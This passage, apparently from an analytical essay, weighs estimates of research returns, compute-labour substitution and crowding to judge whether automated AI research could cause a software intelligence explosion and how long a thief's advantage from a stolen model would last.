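Full automation is the most demanding assumption, because the feedback is weaker while people still do some of the work. If r is 1.2 but a 1% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by only 0.8%, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, just below one, and the eightfold advantage fades very slowly. It falls to 7 by the time the thief's software would have become 8 times as efficient without the theft, and to 6.2 by the time it would have become 64 times as efficient. With full automation, the advantage would have grown to 25 and 198 at those two points. Near the threshold, a small difference in how much of the work AI does can determine whether the advantage slowly shrinks or grows many times larger.

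*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions whether one number can describe the software. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. A model that treats them as one quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's early GPT models, which the paper calls implausible.

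The thief's own model might be cheap to run but unable to do some essential part of the research. A stolen model that could do that part would remove a bottleneck that extra copies of the thief's model could not. Progress with and without the stolen model would then follow different equations, as it does for a thief with only human researchers, and the advantage could grow for a while even with r below one. If both models could do the same tasks and the stolen one was only cheaper to run, the simple calculation would fit better. Ord thinks the equation itself describes an explosion of AI labour more than one of intelligence, and he regards it as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

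### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The result also holds if the thief's stock of chips grows in the same way with and without the theft. Q then changes faster over time, but by the same amount on both paths, so the gap in Q doesn't change. Whether the advantage fades or compounds still depends on r, but either happens sooner.

The result can change if the theft brings the thief more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this kind of feedback. In the model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive, so better AI software might speed up chip design, and better chips would allow more software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback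 together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This can happen even if software research alone would not produce explosive growth.

Under a simple extension of the equation, the thief with r at 0.7 would keep its advantage from fading only if each doubling of software efficiency brought it at least 35% more compute than it would otherwise have had. A 35% increase would exactly offset the slowdown when there is no crowding, since each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. With a smaller increase the advantage fades more slowly than with none, and with a larger one it compounds.

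In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. They also report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Epoch AI likewise says that software and hardware progress together could produce explosive growth under much weaker conditions than software progress alone.

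A thief may find it harder to turn better software into more chips than the economy as a whole does. It would have to earn money from the stolen model or spend public money, and then find a willing seller. If other countries refused to sell, it would need its AI researchers to improve its own chip designs and factories, and new factories take years to build.

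## What returns does the historical record show?

The number of chips a thief can buy depends on politics and markets, but r is a property of research. Economists have tried to estimate it from past research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. Their estimates come from fields where people did the research.

### Two ways to estimate r

A quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. This gives r when both grow steadily, but it can be badly wrong when they don't. If a team of ten people never grows but keeps finding improvements, efficiency rises while research input stays flat, so the division gives an infinite r. Yet the team's progress is slowing as the easy ideas run out. Few real fields are so extreme, but many may be partway through the same slowdown. Erdil and colleagues show that the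 division works well if research input keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead if λ is small.

The slower way is to estimate θ, λ and β by fitting Jones's equation to a record of software efficiency at many dates and the research input between them. Three unknowns require at least four dates, and more if progress is noisy. Real progress is noisy, so Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the equation, including sudden jumps. They then choose the values that make the observed record most probable, and repeat the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates vary.

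Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input is a valid way to estimate r when both rates are constant, but constant rates make it harder to estimate λ and β separately. A field with little crowding and fast-growing difficulty could produce the same record as one with more crowding and slower-growing difficulty. Even a good estimate of r would therefore leave it uncertain how quickly a thief's advantage would fade or compound.

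### The best record: a chess program

Stockfish is a free chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Programmers propose changes, and a network of computers called Fishtest checks whether each change makes the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as research input. They measured software efficiency by converting gains in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They counted about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 data points.

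The fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error (the typical chance error in an estimate) of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below one, so Stockfish could be on either side of the threshold. Crowding is severe, since doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%.

If a thief's AI researchers faced the same exponents, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the last, so the thief would lose its advantage slowly. An eightfold advantage would still be 5.9-fold by the time the thief would have reached 8 times its starting efficiency without the theft, and 4.5-fold by the time it would have reached 64 times.

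Stockfish also shows that the quick method can be far off. The number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. From the growth rates alone, the field would have seemed far above the threshold.

Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than any other software field because Stockfish has the best data. The data also measure running efficiency, which the equation for full automation requires. But the evidence that testing drove progress is weaker than the number of data points suggests. Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under a version in which tests mattered as under one in which they did not, which is a modest margin. People may also run more tests when they expect improvements,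 in which case good prospects explain some of the apparent effect of testing. Separating the two would require something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, and the researchers did not find it.

The Stockfish estimate may reflect the returns to experimental compute more than the returns to researchers, because its input is tests, and running more tests takes more computers rather than more people.

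### Fields with only one growth rate

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one number for progress, an average growth rate over several years. They measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The table gives these results alongside those for Stockfish and the whole American economy.

| Field | Evidence of progress | Research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | r from dividing growth rates |
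|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 255 data points, 2013 to 2024 | Tests run | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | One rate: doubling every 9 months, 2012 to 2022 | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | One rate: doubling every 11 months, 2015 to 2019 | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | One rate: doubling every 2 years, 1997 to 2018 | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
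| Linear programming | One rate: doubling every 6.3 years, 1998 to 2018 | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| US economy | Yearly figures, 1948 to 2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

The ranges for the four fields with a single growth rate are 90% intervals. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources under fixed constraints.

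One growth rate cannot determine three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues began with a very broad guess and revised it using the data. Their initial guess for r had a median of one and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. The growth rate narrowed that range a great deal, but the estimates still depend on the initial guess, and a single observation can't show whether the equation fits the field.

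The separate estimates of λ and β look wrong. In all four fields the median estimate of λ is above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. But a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong crowding, where researchers get in each other's way more than they help each other. The ratio r may be more reliable than λ and β separately, but these fields give little guidance on how quickly an advantage would fade or compound.

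SAT solvers are the only field in the table whose whole interval lies above one, but the evidence for this is thin. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years with a finding, taken from a study's summary, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They add that progress was much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

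The choice of fields may also favour high values of r, because researchers mostly measure software progress in fields that have had some. A field where research effort grew for years without bringing progress would have an r near zero. Forethought cites a broad survey of algorithms, which found that close to half of the types it covered had barely improved over several decades when used on very large problems.

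*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, condenses these results into a single return of 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates range from 0.83 to 3.5. However, it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in its difficulty exponent.

### The American economy

The longest record covers the whole American economy. Here A is total factor productivity, a measure of how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Bloom and colleagues estimated research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Assuming no crowding (λ = 1), they found a β of about 3.1 and therefore an r of about 0.32.

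Erdil and colleagues fitted their own version to the same data and got about 0.25. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because productivity and research input rose almost in parallel. The 67 yearly figures contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones would.

The data provide only weak evidence that research effort raised productivity. If research had no effect, a link at least as strong as the measured one would appear about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out coincidence. The estimate of r therefore depends on believing, for other reasons, that more researchers lead to more productivity. That belief is reasonable, but the estimate of 0.25 has much less support than its small standard error suggests.

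Even if this estimate is right, it may be a poor guide to AI. The estimates for software are all higher, and an economy includes many industries where a new idea takes years to be used in production.

### Estimates for language models

In a 2025 essay, Anson Ho (one of Erdil's co-authors) and Parker Whitfill applied the single-growth-rate method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They counted papers rather than authors, partly because some researchers are more productive than others. Their central estimate of r was above one in all three fields and highest for language models, where they report that the 90% interval is also above one. But the intervals were wide and overlapped considerably.

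Ho and Whitfill also measured research input at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted each by its share of research spending to combine the two. If a company spends sensibly, the last dollar spent on compute helps research as much as the last dollar spent on salaries, so the shares show how much each input matters. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. That share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, included staff equity, and defined research more broadly. They settled on two thirds for the compute share.

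With those weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, which makes r about 0.96. Changing the weight has little effect, since a share of 59% gives 0.99 and a share of 75% gives 0.93. The measure of research input matters much more, because r for language models is above the threshold when input is measured by papers and slightly below it when input is measured by OpenAI's own staff and chips.

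Cunningham and colleagues reached nearly the same figure in September 2026, as one step in a calculation about present-day AI systems. They assume that software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so r is one however staff and compute are weighted. Their figure for staff growth is the top of a range of two to three times a year. Part of the evidence for it comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

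Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on a third input, the compute that developers use to run AI systems as research assistants. They assume it was still a small part of the total, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input now more than triples each year, software progress must also have sped up for r to remain at one.

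### How fast does AI software improve?

Dividing growth rates also requires knowing how quickly software efficiency grows, and the published figures differ widely. Most of them measure training efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain each year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found yearly gains of 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article from February 2026, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

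The next table combines these rates with three assumptions about research input. The column for tripling matches Cunningham and colleagues' assumption.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Source of the rate | r if research input doubles each year | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
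| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess, all training | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Each value of r is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research input. The pairings are illustrative, because the efficiency rates cover different periods and different parts of training, while the input figures come mostly from a few companies in recent years. Still, the published rates can give an r anywhere from well below one to well above it. Ho's interval alone gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6 if research input triples each year.

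One argument for using the higher rates is that the threefold rate leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Developers' research budgets cover both pretraining and post-training, so comparing the whole budget with progress in pretraining alone makes r too low. Forethought tries to allow for this by combining the estimate for pretraining, a doubling about every eight months, with an informal analysis of the cost of running language models of equal quality, which found a doubling about every 3.6 months. The cost figures also reflect cheaper hardware and falling profit margins, so Forethought settles on a doubling every six months, or fourfold progress a year. It concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. If research input triples each year, fourfold progress gives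 an r of about 1.3.

Ho has little confidence in any exact rate. Estimating one requires knowing how much compute went into many models, how capable they were and when they came out, but companies often keep the compute secret, and capability tests soon become too easy. Some studies fit a trend to only a handful of models, and one such trend implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Ho's 2024 estimate assumed that every developer's software was equally good at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which exaggerates progress.

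He thinks several-fold gains each year are still likely, because different methods support that estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a two- to fivefold gain each year. Even that narrower range gives an r between 0.6 and 1.5 if research input triples.

### What counts as research input?

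The growth of research input, the other rate in the division, is just as hard to measure, because research in one field helps others without appearing in their records. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. They are common in language models, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but left it out for the same reason. Cheaper light came from better electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a single measure of all that research.

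A narrow definition of research input often lowers the estimate of r, because the number of people working in a new field starts small and grows faster than the wider community they draw on. Staff and compute at AI companies have probably grown faster than at universities. If university research contributed to the companies' progress, total research input grew more slowly than the companies' own, and the true r is higher than 0.96. The size of this correction is unclear, because methods invented at universities may not work in the very large training runs that companies use.

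Headcounts have faults that push in both directions:

- Companies count all their employees, many of whom do no research. If the research staff grew more slowly than the rest, a headcount overstates the growth in research input and makes r too low.
- The newest researchers may be less productive than the earlier ones. If so, doubling the staff less than doubles the effective effort, and r is again too low.
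- A count of authors or papers leaves out experimental compute. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, research input grew faster than the count suggests, and r is too high.

The last fault matters most for the table's computer vision and reinforcement learning estimates, which rely on author counts from a period when AI researchers were using more and more compute. The gap between the two language model results, one based on papers and the other on OpenAI's resources, gives some idea of how much this fault can change r.

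### Better data and larger training runs

Some of the measured progress may not come from better algorithms. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, yet according to Epoch AI's article, the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Ho favours two explanations.

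One is better data, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers trained early language models on uncurated web pages, but they train newer ones on heavily filtered text and on material that other models wrote for training. They spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Distillation can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability while using only 3% of the compute needed to train the original.

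If much of developers' progress came from buying data, counting only staff and compute as research input gives researchers credit for gains they did not make. The estimates of r would then be too high for an actor that couldn't keep increasing its spending on data. But strong AI models can write and filter training material, so the gains might continue.

The other explanation is that some methods become more useful as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. In a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with about a sixth of the compute. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed about a twenty-sixth. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, close to the largest runs in the data they used, the Transformer would need less than 1/20,000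 of the compute.

Researchers invented the Transformer once, but its measured contribution to software efficiency kept growing as companies trained larger models. Almost all of the 20,000-fold gain came from the Transformer and one other change of this kind, a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training data. The growth rate of A therefore includes gains that came from larger training runs rather than new research, and those gains stop when compute stops growing.

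A serious weakness of this evidence is that the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the figure for the largest runs extends the trend 100,000-fold. Summaries of the result also give slightly different rates for those runs. Cunningham and colleagues give 2.5 times a year, while Ho gives 2.23. Using Ho's figure would lower r from 0.83 to 0.73 if research input triples. Ho also notes that AI models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger runs would.

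Across computing as a whole, hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, according to Epoch AI, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas. None of the records in the table distinguishes gains due to research effort from gains due to improving computers.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

More historical data would be of limited help, because full automation would be so unlike the past. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed Jones's equation for whole economies in which research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An AI developer that automated its research might increase its research input tenfold or more within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once. It implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes, although they would still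 have to wait for their experiments to finish.

They conclude that researchers should run experiments of their own. One proposal is to train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to measure how much of the improvement comes from each. Another is to give teams of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. A third is to check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can test ideas with little compute.

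These experiments would be expensive, and only a few companies could afford to test methods at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as varying the amount of AI labour on a project instead of the number of people. The cheapest is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

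## What happens to the returns when AI does the research and computing power stays fixed?

Until developers run such experiments, forecasters have to use judgement to adjust the historical estimates. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden did this for the case in which AI systems do all of a developer's research with a fixed amount of compute. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data on the question, and made five adjustments to it.

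| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes models smarter | multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also make gains after pretraining | multiply by 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | cut by about a quarter | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

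### The five corrections

The figure of 1.4 covers only training efficiency, which a developer can also use to train a smarter model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as the smarter model from one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. This is again the exchange rate between weak and strong models, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

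The second correction adds the gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it use tools and finish long tasks). Davidson and Houlden point out that OpenAI developed its reasoning model o1 with such techniques, but they warn that these gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is not based on a measurement. Davidson had earlier guessed that it was between 1 and 2.

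The remaining corrections lower r. The computer vision estimate counts researchers but leaves out the growing compute they had for experiments, so it is probably too high. Davidson and Houlden lower it only modestly. They argue that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs grew as fast as compute did, so a developer could not run more of these experiments than before. They also think post-training research depends less on large experiments.

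We can check the size of this cut using their assumption that labour and experimental compute matter equally (α = 0.5). Lowering r from 4 to 3 is right if the supply of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, half of the growth in research input came from compute, and r should fall to 2.

Growing hardware also gave researchers new scales to work at, each with its own easy discoveries, and those discoveries stop when hardware is fixed. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach one fixed standard halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI's broader measure halved every nine. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to growing scale. However, OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the gap may have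 other causes.

The last correction assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden place about ten tenfold improvements away. Each tenfold improvement then lowers r by 0.17, and they expect three such improvements by 2030. At that pace r would drop below one around 2032, so whether r is still above one at full automation depends on when that happens. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects r to fall slowly at first and faster near the limit, partly because of what he knows of semiconductor history. If he is right, this correction is too large.

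The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Final r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of copies that equal one doubling of training efficiency | 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| The same | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Factor for gains after pretraining | 1.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same | 1.45 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Growth in useful experiments compared with growth in researchers | a third | equal | 0.8 |
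| Improvement in software by 2030 | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 0.7 |

Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year would give the millionfold improvement in the last row between 2024 and 2030. Four of the six alternatives bring r to one or below, and none of them is far-fetched.

### How likely is it that r is above one?

Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. They treat equal proportional steps as equally likely, so r is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This gives r about a 58% chance of being above one, which is the source of their estimate that progress has about a 60% chance of speeding up at first after full automation.

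The 60% therefore follows from the median of 1.2 and the width they chose. With the same width, a median of 1.0 would give 50%, and a median of 0.8 would give 40%. They separately give a chance of about 60% that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. That could happen even with r below one if automation speeds up research enough on the first day. They write that readers should take at most one significant figure of their results seriously.

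The range of r matters more to a thief than its median. Suppose again that a theft multiplies software efficiency by eight, and that the thief's own AI systems would otherwise do all its research. By the time the thief would have reached eight times its starting efficiency without the theft, its eightfold advantage would have fallen to 2.9-fold if r is 0.4, or grown to 10-fold if r is 1.2 and 49-fold if r is 3.6. These figures use Davidson and Houlden's median for crowding and ignore any limit on software. At their median values, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the advantage grows slowly.

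They also tried a simpler check, which ignores gains in capability and counts only reductions in the compute needed to run a model. They again began with an r of 1.4, then lowered it to about 1 because a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and storing a model's weights with less precision. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability. But they left out the three downward corrections from the main estimate, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in full.

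### Greenblatt's estimate from language models

Greenblatt prefers to start from language models because they are closer to the systems in question, although the numbers are rougher. He estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of three to four each year and that compute grows by a factor of four. He thought that research staff had roughly doubled each year, after adjusting for a fall in average quality, and he lowered this to 1.6 times to account for crowding. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

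If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, these figures make λ/β about 1.5. Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives an r of 0.9. Greenblatt first combined the numbers differently but accepted this correction. The result then depends on how much a smarter model adds to research labour. Greenblatt had assumed that one doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 1.1 doublings of research labour, which leaves r at about 1. Davidson argued for two, which makes r 1.8.

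Greenblatt accepted most of this argument and raised his probability that software alone could sustain an explosion from about 50% to about 60%. His agreement with Davidson and Houlden is weaker support than it seems, because he reached 60% after hearing Davidson's case. He was also judging a harder condition, that progress continues until software is more than 500 times ahead of its trend, while they meant only that progress speeds up at first. He saw less need than they did for downward corrections. Applying their corrections for hardware scale and worsening returns to his figures lowers 1.8 to about 0.7.

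### How much of research is labour?

All of these estimates depend on the labour share, α. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. With α at 0.5, this speeds up research only about 15-fold. The 30-fold increase in researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 because of crowding, and the 30-fold increase in thinking speed, which causes no crowding, multiplies it by a further 5.5.

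The severity of the crowding is also disputed. Davidson at one point favoured a λ of 0.4. Greenblatt objected that 1,000 researchers would then achieve no more than one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. He suggested about 0.55, and the published calculation uses 0.6.

Two kinds of evidence give different values for α. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%, which implies an α of about 0.78. Ho and Whitfill weighted OpenAI's research inputs by its budget, which gives an α of about a third. Companies may be unable to hire as many good researchers as they want, in which case budgets understate labour's importance.

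Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI is λ/β, which leaves out the labour share α, so it does not by itself show that language models are close to the threshold. With α at the lower figure of a third, r is 0.32. Multiplying by 2 for smarter models and by 1.45 for gains after pretraining raises r to 0.93. Correcting for hardware scale and worsening returns then lowers it to about 0.37.

### What if labour can't replace experiments?

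So far we have assumed that α stays the same however much labour there is. Critics of the idea of a software explosion doubt this. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, most of them may end up waiting for experiments. Davidson gives the example of researchers who think ten billion times faster than people. Thinking even faster would not help them, and only more compute would.

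Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu use the standard constant-elasticity formula for research input, F:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), and 1 − γ is the labour share α. Davidson and Houlden assume this case.

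When σ is below one, the two inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. Extra cooks help only until every oven is in use. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows research input when γ is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, with both inputs starting at 1.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
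| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research input. At the start, 1% more labour raises research input by 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold increase, by 0.01%. With σ at 0.8, the gains shrink more slowly, to 0.36% after a tenfold increase and 0.24% after a hundredfold increase.

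At any moment, r equals λ/β multiplied by this contribution of labour. Davidson and Houlden's median values make λ/β 2.4, so r is above one only while 1% more labour adds at least 0.42% to research input. If σ is 0.8, labour can grow less than fourfold before its contribution drops below that. Full automation, as they define it, multiplies labour by 900, which would leave r at about 0.4 from the first day. Research would still speed up about eightfold at the moment of automation, before any allowance for crowding, but it would then slow down.

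Whitfill and Wu work out when progress can keep accelerating without limit on fixed compute. In the notation used so far, their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × α is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below zero |

The last condition requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition fairly implausible. But the result describes what happens eventually, and a σ just below one behaves much like a σ of one for a long time.

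A thief whose research depends entirely on a fixed number of experiments would steadily lose its advantage. With β at 0.25, an eightfold advantage from the theft would shrink to 3.9-fold by the time the thief would have reached eight times its starting efficiency without the theft, and to 2.4-fold by the time it would have reached 64 times.

### What companies' choices reveal about σ

Before Whitfill and Wu, the main estimate in this debate came from a 2014 study of capital and labour in factories, which may have little bearing on AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how four AI companies responded to prices. Their 27 yearly observations run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They assume that AI systems did no research work in those years.

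The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of compute halves. If σ is 1, compute per employee doubles. If σ is 2, it quadruples, and if σ is 0, it doesn't change. So the response of compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices gives an estimate of σ.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard error to 0.66, which still leaves σ well above one.

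Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading training runs, so the price of a useful experiment rises as those runs grow. If training runs become ten times larger while compute becomes three times cheaper, each such experiment costs more than three times as much. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace frontier experiments at all.

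The gap between the two versions persisted in most of their checks. They got 2.30 and −0.01 using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 using only data from 2020 onward. To try to rule out some other factor that moved wages and compute use together, they replaced the companies' own wages with local wages for skilled workers and got 2.77 and 0.13.

One check did lower the first estimate of σ, from 2.58 to 0.89. In it, Whitfill and Wu assumed that software efficiency doubles every eight months, because better software makes each hour of computing go further and so lowers the effective price of compute by more than the rental price of chips suggests. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above one to below it. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so it is also compatible with a σ of exactly one, the value that Davidson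 and Houlden assumed.

The data are weak for both versions. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and do not separate researchers from other employees. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based this on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, while its budget for 2024 alone was about $1 billion. A constant error of this kind would not bias the first version. But the second version measures frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so the assumption keeps their number the same every year.

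There is still an argument for the second version. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change the result, but the result changed completely. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version for this reason when they first published the analysis, though they did not think the evidence was strong. Both later worked with Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive.

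The second version also raises a problem for Davidson and Houlden's reasoning. They cut r only from 4 to 3 to account for compute no longer growing, because they believed that the most useful experiments are frontier-sized. Under the same assumption, Whitfill and Wu find that labour can hardly replace experiments. If frontier experiments matter most, the correction for past compute is small, but the shortage of compute after automation is much more serious.

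### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

Davidson replied to Whitfill and Wu that better software would also increase the number of experiments, which they had held fixed. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research labour and experiments then grow in proportion, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, even when σ is far below one.

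Whitfill then worked out what happens if the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates. If σ is below one, the slower kind holds research back. An explosion needs returns above the threshold in both kinds, unless the software that runs AI researchers improves so easily that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. He said the exchange had changed his mind about how much σ matters. He also thought σ might fall over time, so that progress would accelerate for a while and then fade.

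The computing power needed for experiments may fall more slowly than the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Greenblatt distinguishes experiments that use or adjust an existing model from those that train a new one. The computing power needed for the first kind falls as fast as that needed to run an AI researcher, but for the second kind it probably falls more slowly, so developers would have to make do with training experiments that are increasingly small compared with their leading models.

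Frontier-sized experiments are the hardest case for Davidson's reply. Suppose a developer doubles its software efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice as much effective compute. Each frontier-sized experiment then also needs twice as much effective compute, so the developer can run only as many as before. Running more of them would require more chips.

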